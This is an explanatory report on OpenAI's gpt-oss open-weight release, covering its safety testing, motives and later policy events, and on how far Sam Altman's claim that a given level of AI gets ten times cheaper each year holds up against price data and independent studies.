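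OpenAI judged the two altered versions by its Preparedness Framework, internal rules that class dangerous abilities as High or Critical and require matching safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. According to the accompanying paper, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, both performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level for biological risk.

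OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to the biological risk from open models, because others were already about as capable. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that OpenAI brought in as an outside assessor, found that the altered gpt-oss-120b generally did better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1. OpenAI replied that Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, both released while it was still testing, had since caught up. If unaltered rivals could match the altered gpt-oss, the comparison was cautious. But a developer can use the same argument whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model, so each release makes the next easier to justify even as the total risk grows.

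SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed OpenAI's testing and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. This external review made OpenAI's conclusion more credible, but it could not determine what attackers might do later with better methods, when the weights will still be available.

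### Why OpenAI changed course

Competition from China best explains the timing. OpenAI had known the arguments for open weights for years and set out many of them in its 2024 comment to the NTIA, but Altman promised a new strategy only after R1 appeared. OpenAI told reporters the release was a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Goldman thought it was also "clearly a strategic response" to open competitors.

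Customer demand better explains the kind of model OpenAI chose. Banks and hospitals that cannot send their data to OpenAI's computers may still want a good reasoning model, and gpt-oss runs on hardware they can buy. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the models with Orange, a French telecoms company, and Snowflake, a data company, among others. The two models compete less with OpenAI's own products than GPT-5 would have if its weights had been released, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described them as "complementary" to the rest of its range.

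Altman also presented the release as patriotic. He said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) linked this remark to American developers' fear of losing to China. In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan that encouraged open-weight models. The plan made the release politically welcome, but it cannot have prompted OpenAI's decision, because the company had announced its model almost four months earlier.

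The remaining possible motive is principle, which Altman's phrase about history implied, but an older email casts doubt on it as the main one. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or another company did. He expected the release to discourage others from publishing equally capable models and make it harder for newcomers to raise money. OpenAI never released that model. The email came to light in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026) published the passage.

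Altman wrote the email privately to people he answered to, so it is better evidence of his thinking than a press statement. It shows that he saw open weights as a tool against competitors more than two years before he spoke of being on the wrong side of history. It does not prove that he had the same motive in 2025, when DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot already had strong open models and money to build more. However, a company acting mainly on principle would have had less reason to withhold its base models and training data, neither of which the safety tests covered.

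### What OpenAI has done since

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of specialised open-weight models for content moderation, which it made by retraining the two gpt-oss models. A developer supplies a written content policy, and the model classifies text by whether it breaks that policy.

In July 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models. Brockman told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", though he avoided directly opposing a ban, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. The next day Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, but not OpenAI, published a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open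 AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading sellers of closed models, would gain most from a crackdown.

According to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, Altman said that day that he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, and he welcomed the Nvidia chief executive's support for the letter. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed it among the signatories. Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Forlini suspected that OpenAI was worried about officials dictating which models companies could sell, since it had to work closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 Sol that summer.

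The letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also defends distillation as a widely used technique. It distinguishes distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" and recommends targeted legal measures against such efforts. OpenAI could therefore sign it and still ask Congress for sanctions in November. OpenAI's complaint depends on whether breaking a company's terms of use is enough to make distillation unlawful, which the letter does not address.

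Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was much more hostile to open weights. He wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that he also said he might accept open weights for a model with K3's level of added risk. In the same X post, Ball said he did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. Ten weeks later, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of extracting its models' reasoning. The two statements can both be true, but Ball's weakens any suggestion that Moonshot caught up mainly by copying.

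On a podcast that August, Altman said he feared that a few companies, models or people might control AI. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not opened its own frontier models, and named only the two original gpt-oss models as its open-weight releases. OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b as a public benchmark for its new chip that month, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

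The GPT-6 family is closed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for selected business customers, with access through ChatGPT subscriptions and the API to follow. The price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* (吴, 2026). The cheaper GPT-6 models that followed that autumn are also available only through OpenAI's products and paid services. OpenAI's list of research releases and its *Product News and Updates* include no open-weight model between July and 10 November.

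OpenAI has a commercial reason to withhold weights, since it pays for its research by selling access to its models. For Astra it also has a safety reason that did not apply to gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had never given a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had justified releasing gpt-oss-120b by saying that even a version deliberately altered for misuse stayed below the High level. Astra exceeds that level without any alteration, so OpenAI could not make the same case for publishing its weights.

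## The claim that a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper each year

On 9 February 2025, nine days after his Reddit remark about open source, Altman published a short essay on the economics of AI, *Three Observations*. He made three claims:

- A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he chiefly meant computing power and data.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
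- The social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

If intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which we can call one step. Suppose a task costs $10 on today's best model and prices fall tenfold in a year. The same level then costs $1, one step more costs $10, and two steps more cost $100. Last year's level can therefore get much cheaper while the newest level costs as much as before, or more.

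Altman claimed that value grows faster than exponentially, and so saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. When each step costs ten times as much as the last, its value must also rise tenfold for investors to keep the same return. If value grows faster than exponentially, it eventually exceeds the cost. Altman gave no measurements to support the claim about value, but he did give a numerical example of falling costs, which anyone can check against OpenAI's prices.

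### The 150-fold example

Altman wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. The table shows OpenAI's list prices in dollars per million tokens. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same figures for GPT-4. Blended prices count three input tokens for every output token and match those Epoch AI uses.

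| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Blended | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 30.00 | 60.00 | 37.50 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 7.50 | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 143-fold |
| GPT-4o, newer version | August 2024 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 4.38 | 9-fold |

GPT-4o was thus between four and 12 times cheaper than GPT-4, depending on the version and whether one compares input or output prices. Only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, comes close to Altman's figure. It was 200 times cheaper for input and 100 times cheaper for output, and the midpoint is 150. Altman probably meant GPT-4o mini, but he did not explain his calculation in the essay.

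In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o mini solved 48% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 23% for GPT-4, and users preferred its answers. But it scored below GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

The example also implies a much faster rate than the one Altman claimed. A 150-fold fall in 16 months is about 43-fold a year, while a tenfold yearly fall would have cut the price only about 22-fold in that time. The price of GPT-4o itself fell between four- and fivefold a year. Even that is much faster than Moore's law, which Altman stated as a doubling every 18 months, or 1.6-fold a year.

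He could have found better support for his rule in a competitor's prices. Four days before the essay appeared, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat GPT-4's score on MMLU at a blended price of $0.18 per million tokens. The price of matching GPT-4's score had fallen about 17-fold a year since GPT-4's launch.

### What independent studies measured

The venture-capital firm a16z published the same estimate of a tenfold yearly fall in November 2024, before Altman did. Later researchers reached very different numbers, largely because they measured different things.

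In its 2025 study, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which any model could match each of several well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the test. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls came from the most recent year of data, and Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

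*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. That figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the fall was almost half as large.

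Epoch AI looked again at how fast costs were falling in September 2026, this time also measuring the cost per question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 47% every quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023.

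Economists who study the whole market find much slower falls. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores and estimated that the price of a model of constant capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

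| Source | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest token price for a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | Token price of economy models | 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Average token price, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

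Zhu's estimate depends on the treatment of errors in the capability scale and the choice of benchmarks. The alternatives give price falls of 29% to 59% a year, all far below the 90% that a tenfold drop would require. Tracking each model's own price would show a fall of only 7% a year, because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and instead launch a better one at a similar price. The average list price rose by about 7% a year, so the whole fall in capability-adjusted prices came from customers getting more capable models for their money.

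### Why single benchmarks fall faster than the average

The cost of a fixed score depends only on the cheapest model that reaches it, so one new model can lower it immediately, even if every other price stays the same. Zhu gives every listing equal weight, including models that few customers choose. Zhu also calculated a version weighted by use for 56 models with usage records from 2025. The adjusted price fell roughly 20-fold a year with weighting and sevenfold without it. The sample is small and the margin of error is wide, but the result suggests that an unweighted average understates the savings of customers who switch models.

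The two approaches gave very different results for early 2026. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, used data from Artificial Analysis to track the cheapest model at a fixed score on an index of nine tests. The cost per task fell about 56-fold, from $1.22 in February to $0.022 in August. Zhu found no fall in the average adjusted price from January to July. A few exceptionally cheap models could explain both results.

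Developers can also train a small model to do well on a particular kind of test. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only seven- to tenfold in games. Some models may have seen the test questions during training. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Without those six, the estimated yearly fall shrank from 40% to 29%. A business that needs broad knowledge or reliability may therefore save less than the benchmark figures imply.

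The rate also depends on how recently a level was first reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first developer to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. In their most striking example, from the early phase, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. That is a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast between score bands on the same test, with costs falling 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

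### OpenAI's own prices in 2026

OpenAI's autumn releases follow the same pattern. The company priced GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's rate. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

That is nearly a sevenfold fall in under three months. At that rate, the fall over a full year would be more than a thousandfold, which no study of a longer period supports. The three-month fall fits Roodman and Bye's finding that the steepest cuts come soon after a level is first reached.

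The price of OpenAI's best model has changed far less. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in March 2023, o1 cost the same in January 2025, and GPT-6 Astra cost $50 at its launch in September 2026. The input price fell more, from $30 to $10, but that is only a threefold drop in three and a half years.

### Why costs fall

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They took the fall in open-weight prices, divided out the fall in chip prices, and attributed the remainder to better methods. The remainder was about threefold a year, a larger effect than any other cause they considered. They estimated the effect of thinner profit margins by comparing how much prices fell for closed and open models.

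Their category of better methods includes improved training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, so it does not show how much distillation contributed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may explain why high scores get cheaper faster than low ones, but they did not test this.

Chips account for a smaller share of the price decline. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as computing in general. According to a16z, developers have also trained small models on far more text than researchers once thought worthwhile, which makes a model of a given size more capable without raising the cost of running it.

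When several companies host the same open-weight model, they compete mainly on price and speed, and a16z credited open releases by Meta and Mistral with reducing profits throughout the industry. Closed models fairly soon face competition from open models that perform as well. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

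Some of the fall may be temporary. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) claims that oversupply has forced providers to sell below the cost of running their models to win customers. If so, investors are covering part of the cost, and prices could rise when they stop. List prices do not show whether, or how far, providers are selling at a loss. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year but warned that it might slow, because a model probably needs some minimum number of parameters for a given ability.

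### Why bills can still rise

Many customers' AI bills have not fallen tenfold a year. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and an agent may call a model many times to finish one job. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, even as the price per token generally declined. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

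This does not contradict Altman's claim, which concerns a given level of AI. His logarithm claim implies that customers who always want the newest level will pay heavily for it. Those who can stay at last year's level should save money, unless they spend the savings on more AI use.

Many users respond to lower prices by using AI much more, as Altman predicted. CatalystNeuro wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers to find out how often researchers reused certain datasets. At March 2026 prices, the job would have cost several thousand dollars, so the company could have afforded only a sample. By August it cost a little over $100. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding rose sharply. OpenAI's total spending on computing is growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our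 latest work*.

More use explains a higher total bill, but not a higher bill for the same piece of work. The evidence on the cost of the same work is less favourable to Altman. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen, but the data were too weak to refute the 13-fold estimate. They relied on a single measurement of how many tokens each model used and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a company also pays for failed attempts, automatic checks and the employee who approves the result. Those costs may not fall as fast as the price of an answer.

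### Altman's later statements on cost

Altman made a stronger claim at the Federal Reserve in July 2025, saying that "we" had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence by more than tenfold a year for five years (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). Epoch AI's data support roughly that rate for part of the period. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU fell about tenfold a year, from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024. OpenAI made the early cuts, down to $2 in March 2023, but Meta and Google made the later ones.

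He also said that the industry seemed about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". More than a year later, OpenAI still charged its business customers by the token. The phrase is closest to true for simple questions, which GPT-5.6 Luna can answer for a fraction of a cent, and furthest from true for long jobs on the newest models.

In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Altman said OpenAI would invest in chips and energy to make AI "super abundant and super cheap". He expected most companies like OpenAI to earn more money at lower margins. Falling prices for older levels of performance fit that forecast, but OpenAI's margins can't be inferred from them, because its costs have been falling too.
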